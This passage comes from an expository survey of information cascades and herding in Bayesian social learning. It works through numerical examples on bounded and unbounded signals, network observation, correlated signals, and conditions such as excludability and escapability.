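- after a choice of H, l becomes l/4 + 1/2.

Each choice of L moves l a quarter of the remaining distance to 2, and each choice of H moves it three quarters of the remaining distance to 2/3, so l never reaches either value. Starting from 1, repeated choices of L move l to 1.25, 1.44 and 1.58, and to 1.90 after the eighth.

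Since l is a martingale given H, it has to converge. It cannot settle strictly between the edges, because both actions would go on occurring there and each would shift l by a definite amount. It therefore ends at 2 or at 2/3, and its average must stay at 1:

2w + (2/3)(1 - w) = 1.

So a wrong herd has probability w = 1/4 in state H. In state L, the martingale is 1/l, the odds of H against L, which ends at 1/2 or 3/2. The probability x of a wrong herd on H then satisfies (3/2)x + (1/2)(1 - x) = 1, so x = 1/2. Wrong herds are more common in state L because signals for L are weaker, so a herd on H needs less public evidence.

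These figures are calibrated as well. A herd on L forms in a quarter of cases when H is true and in half when L is true, so two thirds of herds on L are right. An average of 37.5 percent of populations herd wrongly across the two states. People who relied on their own signals alone would be wrong 43.75 percent of the time.

No cascade ever starts here, because however long the run of L choices, someone whose signal is close enough to 1 would still choose H. A herd still starts with probability 1. When l is near 2, a single choice of H lowers it to about 1, and because l converges, it can make only finitely many jumps of that size. People stop choosing H because the signals required become too rare. In state H, the chance that the next person chooses H is (2 - l)/(2l), which is 50 percent for the first person, 30 percent after one choice of L, and 2.6 percent after eight. This chance shrinks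 so fast that, with probability of about 0.17, everyone chooses L although H is true.

In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call this outcome a limit cascade and regard its practical implication as essentially the same as a cascade's, since society may fix on the wrong action forever. An observer who sees only the choices would have trouble telling the two apart. They differ in how a dissenter would affect the public belief. If the ninth person chooses H after eight choices of L, l drops from 1.90 to 0.97 and the public weight on L drops from 66 to 49 percent. Her one choice outweighs the eight before it because everyone can infer that only a strong signal would have led her to choose H.

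### How far past the threshold beliefs can go

Herrera and Hörner (2012), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Information Cascades*, show that whether cascades occur depends on how actions change the public odds, not on whether signals are discrete or continuous. Their condition is that higher odds before an action always lead to higher odds after that same action. At the edge of the cascade set, everyone takes the herd's action, so that action leaves the odds unchanged. If the condition holds, a population that starts below the edge must therefore stay below it. If it fails, beliefs can cross the edge and start a cascade.

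Discrete signals always violate it. As the public belief in L grows, people with a moderately contrary signal eventually start choosing L too. A choice of L then suddenly becomes weaker evidence, and the odds that follow it drop. Just before that point, the same choice is stronger evidence and can raise the odds enough to start a herd.

Continuous signals may violate it too. In one of Herrera and Hörner's examples (with the states relabelled), the signal is uniform between 0 and 1 in state L and has density (3/2)(1 - s²) in state H. The edge is at l = 3/2, where the public weight on L is 60 percent. If l is 4/3, people with signals above 1/3 choose L. Such signals have probability 2/3 in state L and 14/27 in state H, so one choice of L raises l to 12/7. The public weight on L goes from 57 to 63 percent, and learning stops.

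Gradwohl and colleagues show that when signals are symmetric between the states, beliefs never jump the edge if private beliefs near a half are at least as common as more extreme ones. They also limit the jump when this condition fails. Let R be the likelihood ratio of the strongest signals, so that the edge is at l = R. One choice can multiply the odds by at most R, so a population that was still learning just before a cascade cannot end with l above R². A lasting wrong herd therefore rests on net evidence worth between one and two of the strongest signals. If those signals are right 70 percent of the time, the public belief puts between 70 and 84 percent on the false state.

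A lower threshold can make a wrong herd less likely, depending on the size of the jump. Gradwohl and colleagues study people who get an extra reward for endorsing L, whichever state is true. With R = 3, an even prior and no jumps, raising the reward from nothing to a quarter of the payoff for being right lowers the weight on L that a herd needs from 75 to 64 percent and doubles the chance of a wrong herd on L, from 1/4 to 1/2. But in an example with four possible signals, raising the reward from 3/7 to 7/13 reduces that chance slightly, from 16.3 to 15.6 percent. At the lower reward, a single endorsement of L starts a cascade. At the higher one, observers discount the first endorsement because the reward may explain it, so people keep learning and the eventual herd rests on more evidence.

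### Why small disclosures can break a herd

A herd stops learning when public belief is still close to the threshold, so a little public news can break it. In the binary model, Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public signal less informative than one person's private signal can break a long-lasting cascade. A cascade breaks when the next person's action depends on her private signal again, though she may still join the crowd.

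To change the action of someone in the cascade who has a contrary signal, a contrary public report must outweigh her remaining belief that the crowd is right. With p = 0.7, she still gives the crowd's action a 56.7 percent chance of being right, so the report must be right more than 56.7 percent of the time. A report that is right only 55 percent of the time changes nobody's action, but it lowers the public belief from 0.753 to 0.714. A second such report lowers it to 0.671, below the threshold of 0.7, and the cascade ends.

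In Smith and Sørensen's example there is no such margin, because l never passes the edge. People are still using their signals, so any contrary news makes dissent a little more likely. Suppose H is true and l is very close to 2. A public report for H that is right 51 percent of the time raises the next person's chance of choosing H from almost nothing to 2 percent. A report that is right 55 percent of the time raises that chance to 11 percent. A report as strong as the strongest private signal for H halves l to about 1, where it started, however many people had joined the herd.

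Once a cascade begins in the binary model, nobody with an ordinary signal will leave it, so only outside news or a better-informed newcomer can break it. But in the continuous example, an ordinary member with a rare signal can end the herd, though this becomes less likely with each person who conforms.

Repeated public disclosures make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate the chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade when private signals are right 75 percent of the time. It is 0.81 without public news, 0.86 if an average of one extra signal of the same quality becomes public, and 0.98 if an average of ten do. If such news never stops arriving, people eventually settle on the correct action.

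Once a cascade is under way, everyone welcomes public information because learning has already stopped and can't be disrupted. But if a public signal slightly more accurate than the private ones arrives before the first choice, it starts a cascade immediately. With p = 0.7, later people are then right only a little more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent without the signal.

The mere suspicion that the state has changed may be enough to break a herd. In Ohio State University's notes, signals are right 90 percent of the time, and the public belief in a cascade is 0.940, above the 0.9 needed to sustain it. After a hundred people have chosen, there is a 10 percent chance that the state is drawn again at even odds. That possibility alone lowers the public belief to 0.896, so the next person follows her own signal. The probability that the crowd switches actions is more than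 9.35 percent, although the state changes only 5 percent of the time.

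## Which signals and patterns of observation rule out a wrong herd?

If signals can be arbitrarily strong, a wrong herd could last only if people became certain of the false state, which happens with probability zero. Smith and Sørensen developed this argument into a theorem about which signals allow wrong herds.

### Bounded and unbounded private beliefs

Private beliefs are bounded if there is a limit, short of certainty, to how strongly a signal can favour either state. They are unbounded if signals of every strength occur in favour of each state, however rarely, though no single signal is conclusive.

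The theorem applies when there are two states and finitely many actions, and people share the same preferences and see every earlier choice. If private beliefs are unbounded, a wrong herd has probability zero, and from some point on everyone chooses the best action. A wrong herd has positive probability when private beliefs are bounded, unless the prior already puts the population in a cascade on the right action.

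The bounded half follows from the martingale property of l. Suppose H is true and there are two actions. While people are still learning, l stays below the edge of the cascade set for L, and one more choice can multiply it only by a limited factor. This puts a fixed ceiling on l, so the average of its final values equals its starting value. If every population ended up in the right cascade, every final value would be below the starting value, and so would the average. Some populations must therefore end up in the wrong cascade.

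When private beliefs are unbounded, l still converges, but it cannot converge to a value where signals still affect choices. At such a value, people who choose L have lower private beliefs in H than people who choose H. Low private beliefs in H are more common in state L, so every choice is evidence about the state and moves l.

The public belief can therefore settle only in the cascade set. With unbounded private beliefs, some signal would change a person's action at any public belief short of certainty, so the cascade set contains only the two certainties. When H is true, the martingale property rules out certainty of L, so the public belief must settle on certainty of H. The population cannot stay on a safe middle action for ever either, because some signals are always strong enough to make a person choose differently.

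This shows that beliefs become correct, but each person might still have a small chance of choosing L. Smith and Sørensen address this possibility with what they call the overturning principle. Anyone who chooses L must think, given everything she knows, that L is at least as likely as H. Observers cannot see her signal, but they know that any signal that could have led to her choice would have left her with that view. After she chooses L, the public belief must therefore give L a probability of at least one half, however low that probability was before. If people chose L infinitely often, the public belief in H would keep falling to a half or lower and could not converge to 1, so people must eventually stop choosing L.

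### An example with no limit on signal strength

Smith and Sørensen use an example in which each signal is a number p between 0 and 1, with density 2p in state H and 2(1 - p) in state L. The private belief in H after signal p equals p, and the probability of a private belief below p is p² in state H and 2p - p² in state L.

With a payoff for matching the state, a person chooses L if her private belief is below 1 - q. She does so with probability (1 - q)² in state H and 1 - q² in state L. Putting these into Bayes' rule gives a simple result:

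- after a choice of L, l becomes l + 2;
- after a choice of H, 1/l becomes 1/l + 2.

Each choice adds 2 to the odds in favour of the state it matches. From an even prior, ten choices of L raise l, the odds on L, from 1 to 21, so the public weight on L is 95 percent. If the eleventh person chooses H, l drops to 0.49 and the weight on L to 33 percent. A single choice of H would still bring the weight down to 33 percent after a thousand choices of L.

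Suppose H is true and the first n people have all chosen L. The next person chooses H with probability

1 - [(2n + 1)/(2n + 2)]²,

which is 9 percent after ten choices of L and 1 percent after a hundred. The chance of dissent shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the sum of 1/n over all n is infinite, so somebody eventually dissents. The probability that the first ten people all choose L is 3.1 percent, and for the first hundred it is 0.3 percent. It tends to zero, whereas in the bounded example of the previous section it levels off at about 17 percent.

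Unbounded signals can also be strong and misleading, but they do not keep overturning right herds. If H is true and the first n people have chosen H, the next person chooses L with probability 1/(2n + 2)². That is 0.2 percent after ten choices and 0.0025 percent after a hundred. These probabilities have a finite sum, so only finitely many people ever dissent. The probability that everyone chooses H is 2/π, or about 64 percent.

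The two kinds of herd differ because a signal that makes H 21 times as likely as L is, by definition, 21 times as common in state H as in state L. The signals that can break a strong herd are therefore far more common when the herd is wrong. The theorem does not limit how long one of them takes to arrive, and the wait can be very long.

### How much depends on the strongest signals

The theorem draws a sharp line between bounded and unbounded beliefs, but the chance of a wrong herd does not jump there. Take the same example and remove every signal that is more than a fraction m in favour of either state. The population now ends with l at R = m/(1 - m) in a herd on L, or at 1/R in a herd on H. Starting from an even prior, the average must stay at 1, so the chance w of a wrong herd satisfies

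wR + (1 - w)/R = 1,

which gives w = 1 - m. The chance is 10 percent if the strongest signals are right 90 percent of the time, 1 percent if they are right 99 percent of the time, and it goes smoothly to zero as m approaches 1.

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish a population in which extremely informative signals are extremely rare from one in which they never occur. They treat the choice between these assumptions as largely a matter of convenience. In a finite crowd, the choice matters less than how strong a signal is likely to appear before everyone has acted.

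Signals may also be unbounded in one direction only. If they can be arbitrarily strong in favour of H but not of L, a wrong herd on L cannot last, but a wrong herd on H is still possible. Herds on H form before the public belief in H reaches certainty, and because long-run beliefs are calibrated, some of those herds must be wrong.

Unbounded signals also no longer rule out wrong herds if they cost anything to obtain. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people eventually stop acquiring them, however small the cost. In the example above, once the public belief q in H is above a half, seeing a signal raises a person's chance of choosing correctly from q to 1 - q + q², a gain of (1 - q)². If a signal costs 1 percent of the payoff from a correct choice, people stop buying signals once the public belief in either state reaches 90 percent. The choice that brings the belief to that level can raise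 it to at most about 92 percent, so between 8 and 10 percent of the resulting herds are wrong.

### Random and mistaken choosers

Some people may choose at random or take an action they did not intend. Smith and Sørensen prove that this noise does not affect long-run learning. If it is equally common in both states and observers know how common it is, they can allow for it when they interpret a choice. Each choice is then weaker evidence, but still informative as long as other people act on their signals. The public belief can therefore settle only in the same cascade set as before, and l is still a martingale. The population still learns the truth if beliefs are unbounded, but can end up believing in the false state if they are bounded.

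A single dissenter has much less effect, however, when some people choose at random. Suppose one person in ten tosses a coin and the public odds are 21 to 1 in favour of L. In the unbounded example, a choice of H lowers the odds only to about 8.4 to 1, because whoever chose it may well have tossed a coin. Without the noise, the odds would fall to 0.49 to 1. It therefore takes several dissenters to do what one could otherwise do, and the coin-tossers themselves never settle on an action.

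People who choose at random do not break a cascade, because their choices carry no information about the state. The people who do break one in the model of Peres, Rácz and colleagues follow only their own signals.

### When people see only some earlier choices

In most settings, people see the choices of a few friends or neighbours rather than everyone's. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, give each person a neighbourhood, a randomly drawn set of earlier people whose choices she sees. Only she knows who is in it, but everyone knows the probabilities with which neighbourhoods form. People no longer share the same history, so there is no single public belief to follow. Acemoglu and colleagues instead study whether the probability that the nth person chooses correctly tends to 1 as n grows.

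One requirement is that the network has "expanding observations". This means that for any fixed position in the line, say the thousandth, the probability that a person sees nobody beyond it tends to zero as that person's own place moves down the line. The condition fails if some finite group is excessively influential, meaning that infinitely many people have at least some fixed positive chance of seeing nobody outside it.

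This is a mild requirement. It is met if everyone sees all earlier choices, only the previous person's choice, or one earlier choice picked at random. It is met even if everyone sees the first person's choice and one other picked at random, because people who know they all see the same first person can discount her choice. It is not met if everyone sees only the first ten people's choices.

Without expanding observations, learning fails whatever the signals, but a herd need not form. Suppose everyone sees only the first person's choice and signals follow the unbounded example. The first person is right with probability 3/4. Each later person is right with probability 15/16 if the first was right and 7/16 if the first was wrong. Overall, each later person has an 81 percent chance of being right, and this never improves. If the first person was wrong, most later people also choose wrongly,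 but a large minority choose correctly.

With expanding observations and unbounded private beliefs, the probability of a correct choice always tends to 1. The proof cannot simply follow public beliefs, because choices in a network can be hard to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, persons 2 to 7 each see only person 1, and person 8 sees all seven. If persons 1 to 4 choose L and persons 5 to 7 choose H, person 8 should assign H a probability of 96 percent before looking at her own signal, even though L leads by four choices to three. Half of the six people who saw person 1 choose L went against her, which is much more likely if H is true.

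Acemoglu and colleagues therefore track how often people are right. Someone who sees one earlier person's choice can match that person's accuracy by copying it. With unbounded private beliefs, the observer can do strictly better, because she sometimes receives a signal strong enough to justify a different choice. In the unbounded example, if the person she sees is right with probability x in either state, the observer is right with probability 1 - x + x². If everyone sees only the person immediately ahead, accuracy rises from 75 percent for the first person to 81, 85 and 87 percent for the next three, and to about 99 percent for the hundredth. Someone who sees several people can do at least this well by using only the choice of the most accurate one. Expanding observations ensure that late choosers can learn from other late choosers, so the improvements accumulate.

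The paper gives the exact boundary between success and failure of learning for one family of random networks. Suppose the nth person sees each earlier person independently with probability A/(n - 1)^C, where A and C are positive constants. Learning succeeds if C is below 1 and fails otherwise. At C = 1, a late chooser sees A people on average, and the chance that she sees nobody stays near e^(-A). With A = 3, about 5 percent of late choosers see nobody and rely only on their own signals. Some of them choose wrongly, which keeps the probability of a correct choice below 1, but these individual errors are not a wrong herd.

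With bounded private beliefs, learning fails in most of these networks. For example, once the person ahead is right more often than the strongest signal, anyone who sees only her has no reason not to copy her. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that learning also fails if everyone sees all earlier choices, or if everyone samples the same fixed number of earlier people at random.

They also find networks in which learning succeeds with bounded signals. In these, the nth person sees nobody with probability r(n) and everyone ahead of her otherwise. Learning succeeds if r(n) tends to zero but the sum of r(n) over all n is infinite, as when r(n) = 1/n. As in the model of Peres, Rácz and colleagues, people who follow only their own signals keep arriving, but they become so rare that their mistakes no longer matter. Learning also succeeds if people see a small group instead of nobody, provided that no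 combination of the group's choices could outweigh every private signal.

The paper stresses that the isolation must be random. Suppose instead that everyone knew that the people in prime-numbered positions see no one else's choices. Everyone else could learn the state from those people's choices, but each person in a prime-numbered position would still be wrong as often as someone acting alone, so the probability that the nth person is right would not tend to 1. This fails the paper's standard, but it is hardly a wrong herd, because primes become rarer and the share of wrong choices tends to zero.

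### Correlated signals

In the models so far, people's signals are independent given the state. In practice, people often read the same newspaper or consult the same adviser. In *Social Learning with Correlated Information*, Awaya and Krishna (2026) let each signal repeat the previous person's with probability c and otherwise be a fresh draw. Every signal is equally accurate on its own, but a higher c makes neighbouring signals more likely to match. There are two states, two actions and two possible signals, and everyone sees all earlier choices.

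A herd always forms, and it may be wrong. If c is 1, everyone has the first person's signal, so the herd is wrong whenever that signal is. One might therefore expect the chance of a wrong herd to rise steadily with c. Awaya and Krishna show that it rises over short ranges but drops suddenly at infinitely many points in between. In their example, the prior belief in H is 0.6 and signals are right 70 percent of the time. Their formula gives these values:

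| Chance c that a signal repeats the last one | Chance of a wrong herd |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent signals) | 22.0% |
| just below 0.296 | 25.5% |
| just above 0.296 | 24.7% |
| just below 1/3 | 25.2% |
| just above 1/3 | 22.3% |
| just below 1 | 25.8% |
| 1 (everyone has the same signal) | 30.0% |

To see why the drop occurs at c = 1/3, suppose the first two people choose L and the third has a signal for H. The prior odds of L against H are 2/3, and the first signal multiplies them by 7/3. The second signal may repeat the first, so it multiplies them by only (0.7 + 0.3c)/(0.3 + 0.7c), which is 7/3 when c is 0 but 1.5 when c is 1/3. The third person's signal differs from the second, so it must be a fresh draw, and it multiplies the odds by the full 3/7. The final odds are 1.56 when c is 0, so she chooses L like the others. They fall to exactly 1 at c = 1/3, and above that she chooses H.

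A herd on L now needs a third choice of L, so people reveal more of their signals before it starts. Between the drops, a herd still needs the same number of choices to start, but each choice becomes weaker evidence, and wrong herds become more common.

Awaya and Krishna prove that some correlation between signals can make a wrong herd less likely when the signals are only slightly more accurate than the prior. With a prior of 0.6 and signals that are right 61 percent of the time, their formula gives a 32.4 percent chance of a wrong herd if signals are independent. If one signal in twenty copies the previous one, the chance falls to about 30 percent.

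Correlation cannot remove wrong herds from this model, because a first choice of H agrees with the prior and immediately starts a herd. In the example with 70 percent accuracy, herds that start this way account for 12 percentage points of the chance of a wrong herd, whatever the value of c.

Correlated signals also make dissent harder to interpret. If nine signals in ten repeat the previous one, someone with a signal for H should choose H even after ten people in a row have chosen L. An observer who believed the signals were independent would take this rational choice for a mistake.

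### A planner who cannot see the signals

Some wrong herds survive even when people care about later choosers, as in Smith and Sørensen's model. In the same model, a planner sees choices but not signals, and decides which action each person should take after each possible signal. She gives each person's payoff a fraction δ of the weight she gives the previous person's, so a δ close to 1 means she is very patient.

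When private beliefs are unbounded, the population settles on the right action whether people are selfish or follow a planner with any discount factor δ below 1. When private beliefs are bounded, a more patient planner keeps people experimenting for longer, but the chance of a wrong herd falls to zero only as δ approaches 1.

In one example, no signal produces a private belief in H above 4/7, so selfish people start a cascade on L once the public weight on L reaches 57 percent. A planner with δ = 0.95 waits until it reaches 70 percent. When the weight is between 60 and 70 percent, her best rule is for the few people whose signals point most strongly to L to choose H and for everyone else to choose L, which reverses the usual meaning of the choices. Those few give up some of their own expected payoff, but everyone after them knows the rule and can read their choices as evidence for L.

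Selfish people would need an incentive to follow such a planner. Smith and colleagues find that an optimal scheme rewards each person if the next person copies her.

The planner eventually stops experimenting because the expected loss from an experiment stays large while the expected benefit shrinks. When the public belief in L is close to certainty, a person who chooses H for the sake of others expects to give up almost the whole payoff from a correct choice. Her choice helps later people only if L is false, and a bounded signal cannot make that likely when it was very unlikely before. So for any δ below 1, the planner at some point prefers to let everyone choose L, even though H may be true and, if it is, nobody will ever find out.

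## Do more states or more actions change the answer?

The theorem that a wrong herd needs signals of limited strength applies to two states and a finite set of actions. A richer set of actions can rule out wrong herds even when every signal is weak. With more than two states, the outcome also depends on what people want, and sometimes on what they believed at the start.

### Actions that reveal every signal

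Banerjee describes a setting that looks much like his own model but produces no herds. Each person draws a signal from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and names her best guess of that mean. Her loss is the square of her error. Suppose that the mean itself comes from a normal distribution centred on 0, and that this distribution and the signals both have variance 1. After n signals the best guess is

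g(n) = [s(1) + s(2) + ... + s(n)] / (n + 1),

so anyone who has seen the last two guesses can work out the latest signal:

s(n) = (n + 1) × g(n) - n × g(n - 1).

If the first person guesses 3 and the second guesses 4, later people can infer that both had a signal of 6. The hundredth person therefore guesses as well as if she had seen all hundred signals, with an expected squared error of 1/101. In Banerjee's terms, the guesses are sufficient statistics, because each contains everything the person who made it knew about the mean. Later people lose no information, so there is no herd externality.

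*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-state version. The state is worth 1 if it is H and 0 if it is L. People may name any number from 0 to 1 and again lose the square of their error, so the best number is a person's own probability of H. Suppose the diners with 60 percent signals had to state a probability that B is better instead of choosing a restaurant. The first, with her signal for A, says 0.39. The second says 0.49 if her signal favours B and 0.30 if it favours A, so the third knows which signal she had. After one signal for A and nine for B, the public belief in B is 0.96.

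This works with any informative signals, however weak. Every informative signal changes a person's answer unless she is already certain, so the cascade set contains only the two beliefs that are certain of a state, as it does with unbounded signals, and people learn the truth. Kartik and colleagues call such preferences responsive, citing Lee's 1993 work on infinite action sets and Ali's 2018 paper on responsiveness.

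With signals of limited strength, any finite set of actions makes wrong herds possible again, though they may be very unlikely. Suppose people must round their answers to the nearest thousandth. With 60 percent signals and an even prior, they keep revealing their signals until the odds reach 1.5^20, or about 3,325 to 1, in favour of one state. By the martingale property, the chance of a wrong herd is about 0.03 percent, compared with 37 percent when there are only two options.

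### Infinite menus that still hide signals

People still herd in Banerjee's 1992 model, which has a continuum of options. A third person who has seen two people choose the same number chooses it too, whether her own signal matches that number, points to another or is missing, so nobody can infer her signal from her choice.

Banerjee blames the payoffs, which reward only the exact number. He conjectures that choices will typically reveal signals if payoffs are continuous and the choices can vary in about as many ways as the signals. In his model, people would reveal more if they were able and willing to invest more when they were more confident. With α = β = 1/2, a third person whose signal contradicts the number the first two chose gives that number a 43 percent chance of being right. If she sized her investment to match, others could tell that her signal was contrary, but not which number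 it named. Banerjee adds that such fine adjustment is often impossible because machines, for example, come in only a few sizes.

A gap in the set of available actions can also cause wrong herds, even with continuous payoffs. Chen takes the guessing problem with two states and removes every number between 0 and 1/2, leaving 0 and the range from 1/2 to 1. People name the permitted number nearest to their probability of H, so anyone whose probability is below 1/4 names 0.

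Suppose H is true, the prior is even, and signals are right 80 percent of the time. If the first two people both have signals for L, they both name 0, and the public belief in H falls to 1/17, or about 6 percent. A third person with a signal for H then has a belief of 20 percent, which is still nearer to 0 than to 1/2, so she also names 0, as does everyone after her. While the public belief in H is at least 1/2, every answer reveals a signal, so the population either enters this herd with l at 16 or learns the truth with l at 0. Since l starts at 1, the wrong herd has probability 1/16.

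The damage is one-sided. If L is true, people always end up at 0, which is correct.

### Signals about a middle state

With two states, a signal against one is a signal for the other. A third state breaks this link. Let the states be 1, 2 and 3, and let each signal be the state plus normal noise with variance 1. Very low signals make a person nearly certain of state 1, and very high ones make her nearly certain of state 3. The best evidence for state 2 is a signal of exactly 2, which is also quite likely in the neighbouring states. Starting from equal probabilities, it raises the probability of state 2 only to

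1 / (1 + 2e^(-1/2)) = 0.45.

So these signals are not unbounded in the sense the two-state theorem suggests, where for each state some signal can make a person nearly certain of it. Kartik and colleagues point out that the same problem arises whenever higher signals always favour higher states and no signal rules out a state. Economists widely assume the first condition, known as the monotone likelihood ratio property.

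A weaker notion, distinguishability, describes what normal signals can do. Suppose someone knows that the state lies in one of two sets and has not ruled out the first. The first set is distinguishable from the second if, whatever their other beliefs, some signals would bring their probability for the first set as close to 1 as one likes. State 2 is distinguishable from state 1, because high signals favour it overwhelmingly, and from state 3, because low signals do. But it is not distinguishable from the set containing both 1 and 3. A signal s multiplies the odds of 1 against 2 by e^(1.5 - s) and the odds of 3 against 2 by e^(s - 2.5), so changing the signal to lower one of these factors raises the other.

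### Why it is enough to rule out wrong actions

Kartik and colleagues build their condition for learning, excludability, on this notion. Excludability requires that, for any two actions a and b, the states in which a is strictly better be distinguishable from those in which b is strictly better, and the reverse. It is therefore a condition on preferences and signals together.

To see why excludability guarantees adequate learning, suppose people choose a but still give some probability to a state in which b is the best action. Under excludability, some signals make this state overwhelmingly more likely than all the states in which a beats b. Anyone who receives such a signal prefers b to a, so she will not choose a, though she may choose some third action. The public belief is therefore outside the cascade set, and people go on learning. They can stop only when one action is best in every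 state they still consider possible, and then knowing which of those states is true would not change their choice. Kartik and colleagues prove the result for any network with expanding observations, not just for a line in which everyone sees all earlier choices.

They illustrate it using normal signals with a standard deviation of 1.2. Action 1 earns 1, 0 and -0.3 in the three states, action 2 earns 0, 0.2 and 0, and action 3 earns -0.3, 0 and 1. State 2 is true, but the prior probabilities are 35 percent for state 1, 10 percent for state 2 and 55 percent for state 3. With this prior, no signal can lead the first person to choose action 2, the right action. Even if people thought states 1 and 3 equally likely, they would have to give state 2 a prior probability of about 55 percent before any signal could lead the first person to choose action 2.

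Yet the population does not get stuck. After someone chooses action 1, a later person with a high enough signal will abandon it, and a low enough signal has the same effect after action 3. In two simulated histories, people switch between these two wrong actions, which gradually raises the public belief in state 2 until someone can choose action 2. Eventually everyone settles on it. With unbounded signals, a single person could have chosen action 2 without this earlier switching.

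Excludability holds here because people's preference between any two actions switches at most once as the state rises. With such preferences, it is enough that, for every state, some signals nearly rule out all lower states and others nearly rule out all higher states. Kartik and colleagues call this condition directionally unbounded beliefs.

The noise must have thin tails to guarantee learning. If its density is instead proportional to e^(-|x|/b), where b measures its spread, no signal can multiply the odds between neighbouring states by more than e^(1/b), and learning can fail. The loss may still be small. For three states and orderly preferences, Kartik and colleagues show that long-run payoffs fall short of the ideal by at most 6e^(-1/(2b)) times the largest absolute payoff, or about 4 percent of it when b = 0.1.

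They show that if excludability fails and the number of states is finite, learning fails for some menu of actions and some prior. Little follows from this about a particular menu or a particular prior, and Chen sets out to fill these two gaps.

### What Chen counts as herding

Chen's "incorrect herding" is broader than a wrong herd. It occurs if the public belief has a positive probability of settling where the best available action earns less on average than people would earn if they knew the state. So, from a given prior, incorrect herding occurs exactly when adequate learning fails.

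The menu with a gap shows the difference. Suppose signals are right 60 percent of the time instead of 80. If the first person has a signal for L, her probability of H is 0.4 and she names 1/2. Everyone after her also names 1/2, whatever her signal, so the public belief in H stays at 0.4. This counts as incorrect herding, although people have settled on a compromise between the states instead of the best answer in state L. The definition also covers cases in which two actions tie in the limit and people never agree on either, but the failures in the examples that follow are wrong herds in the ordinary sense.

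### Adding an action, then changing the noise

In Chen's main example, speculative investors decide in turn what to do about an asset. It is undervalued in state 1, fairly valued in state 2 and overvalued in state 3. Signals are again the state plus normal noise with variance 1.

| Action | Undervalued (1) | Fairly valued (2) | Overvalued (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a large amount | 1 | -1 | 1 |
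| Do not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell a small amount | -2 | -2 | 2 |

Buying pays in state 3 as well as in state 1 because investors can ride the bubble.

Suppose first that investors can only buy or not buy. An investor stays out only if she thinks state 2 is more likely than the other two combined. If she starts with equal probabilities on the three states, even the strongest signal for state 2 raises its probability to only 45 percent, so she buys, and so does everyone else. If the asset is fairly valued, they all lose money and never learn that it is.

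Allowing investors to sell makes a difference even in state 2, although selling is a bad idea there and no signal has become more informative about fair value. From equal probabilities, an investor now sells if her signal is above about 3.01. This happens 50 percent of the time in state 3, 16 percent in state 2 and 2 percent in state 1, so each decision reveals something about the state. A first purchase lowers the public belief in state 3 from 33 to 22 percent, and a first sale raises it to 74 percent.

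More generally, each state now has its own best action. An extreme signal in one direction points to the lowest state people still consider possible, and an extreme signal in the other direction points to the highest. Those two states call for different actions, so people keep learning until they know the state. Learning therefore succeeds from every prior. Excludability still fails, however, because the comparison between buying and not buying has not changed.

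Chen then keeps all three actions and replaces the normal noise with Gumbel noise, which has density exp(-x - e^(-x)) and a much thicker upper tail. No signal can now multiply the odds of state 2 against state 1 by more than e (about 2.7), or the odds of state 3 against state 1 by more than e² (about 7.4), so high signals can no longer overcome a strong public belief in state 1. For example, if states 2 and 3 are equally likely, everyone buys regardless of her signal once the public belief in state 1 reaches 44 percent. Wrong herds on buying now have positive probability from every prior that gives all three states some chance, which Chen calls a full-support prior.

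### Escapability

Two conditions explain these results. Both compare, for every action, the states in which it is strictly best with the states in which another action is better. Escapability requires that the second group, taken together, be distinguishable from the first. Pairwise escapability requires that each state in the second group be distinguishable from each state in the first. Learning fails from some prior if escapability fails, and from every full-support prior if pairwise escapability fails.

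With only two actions and normal noise, buying is strictly best in states 1 and 3. State 2 is distinguishable from each of them but not from both together, so pairwise escapability holds but escapability fails. If agents can also sell, buying is strictly best only in state 1, and both conditions hold. With Gumbel noise, both conditions fail because state 2 is not distinguishable from state 1.

The proof for pairwise escapability shows why a single bad pair of states can make learning fail. Suppose action a is strictly best in state X but not in state Y, and no signal is more than C times as likely in Y as in X. If people learned that a was right in X, they would eventually all choose it. The chances of dissent in X, added up over everyone still to come, would then have a finite sum. At any point in the line, dissent is at most C times as likely in Y as in X, so its chances in Y would also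 have a finite sum. An endless run of a is therefore only limited evidence against Y, and people can never rule Y out while they still think X possible. But the public belief in X is a martingale, so it cannot always fall to zero. With positive probability, people end up thinking both states are possible, and no action is best in both.

The theorem also covers infinite menus if "strictly best" means better than every alternative by some fixed margin. In the menu with a gap, 0 is better than the next-best alternative by 1/4 in state L, so weak signals cause failure. When people may choose any number from 0 to 1, some alternative is always almost as good as the best answer, so the theorem does not apply.

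Escapability is necessary for learning from every prior but not generally sufficient, because evidence that a is wrong may be spread over several states that call for different alternatives, none of which looks better than a. Chen shows that it is sufficient for a finite menu if each state has one best action, the states in which any given action is best form an unbroken interval, and higher signals always favour higher states. The prior then doesn't matter, as long as it has full support. If, in addition, signals are the state plus noise and people do not all agree on one action for every state, the condition reduces to every state being distinguishable from every other. This is the closest analogue of the two-state theorem.

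### When the prior decides

Outside that class, the prior can matter. Chen's counterexample keeps the two actions, buying and not buying, and their payoffs, but changes the signals. In every state, a signal s is equally likely to be positive or negative. A negative signal multiplies the odds of state 1 against state 2 by |s| and does not change the odds of state 3 against state 2. A positive signal multiplies the odds of state 3 against state 2 by s and does not change the odds of state 1 against state 2. The signals can distinguish any two states, but no signal is evidence against both state 1 and state 3.

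If states 1 and 3 are both at least as likely as state 2, everyone buys regardless of her signal. The beliefs that meet this condition form a cascade set that covers a third of all possible beliefs. No finite sequence of choices leads into this set from a full-support prior outside it. The population's beliefs can only approach it in the limit, and whether they do depends on the prior.

Chen compares two priors. One gives the states probabilities of 3/14, 8/14 and 3/14, and the other 4/14, 7/14 and 3/14. Here is how the public odds change if everyone buys:

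| Purchases so far | From (3, 8, 3)/14: odds of 1 and of 3 against 2 | From (4, 7, 3)/14: odds of 1 and of 3 against 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 and 0.38 | 0.57 and 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.69 and 0.69 | 0.86 and 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 1.02 and 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 1.14 and 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 2.02 and 0.72 |

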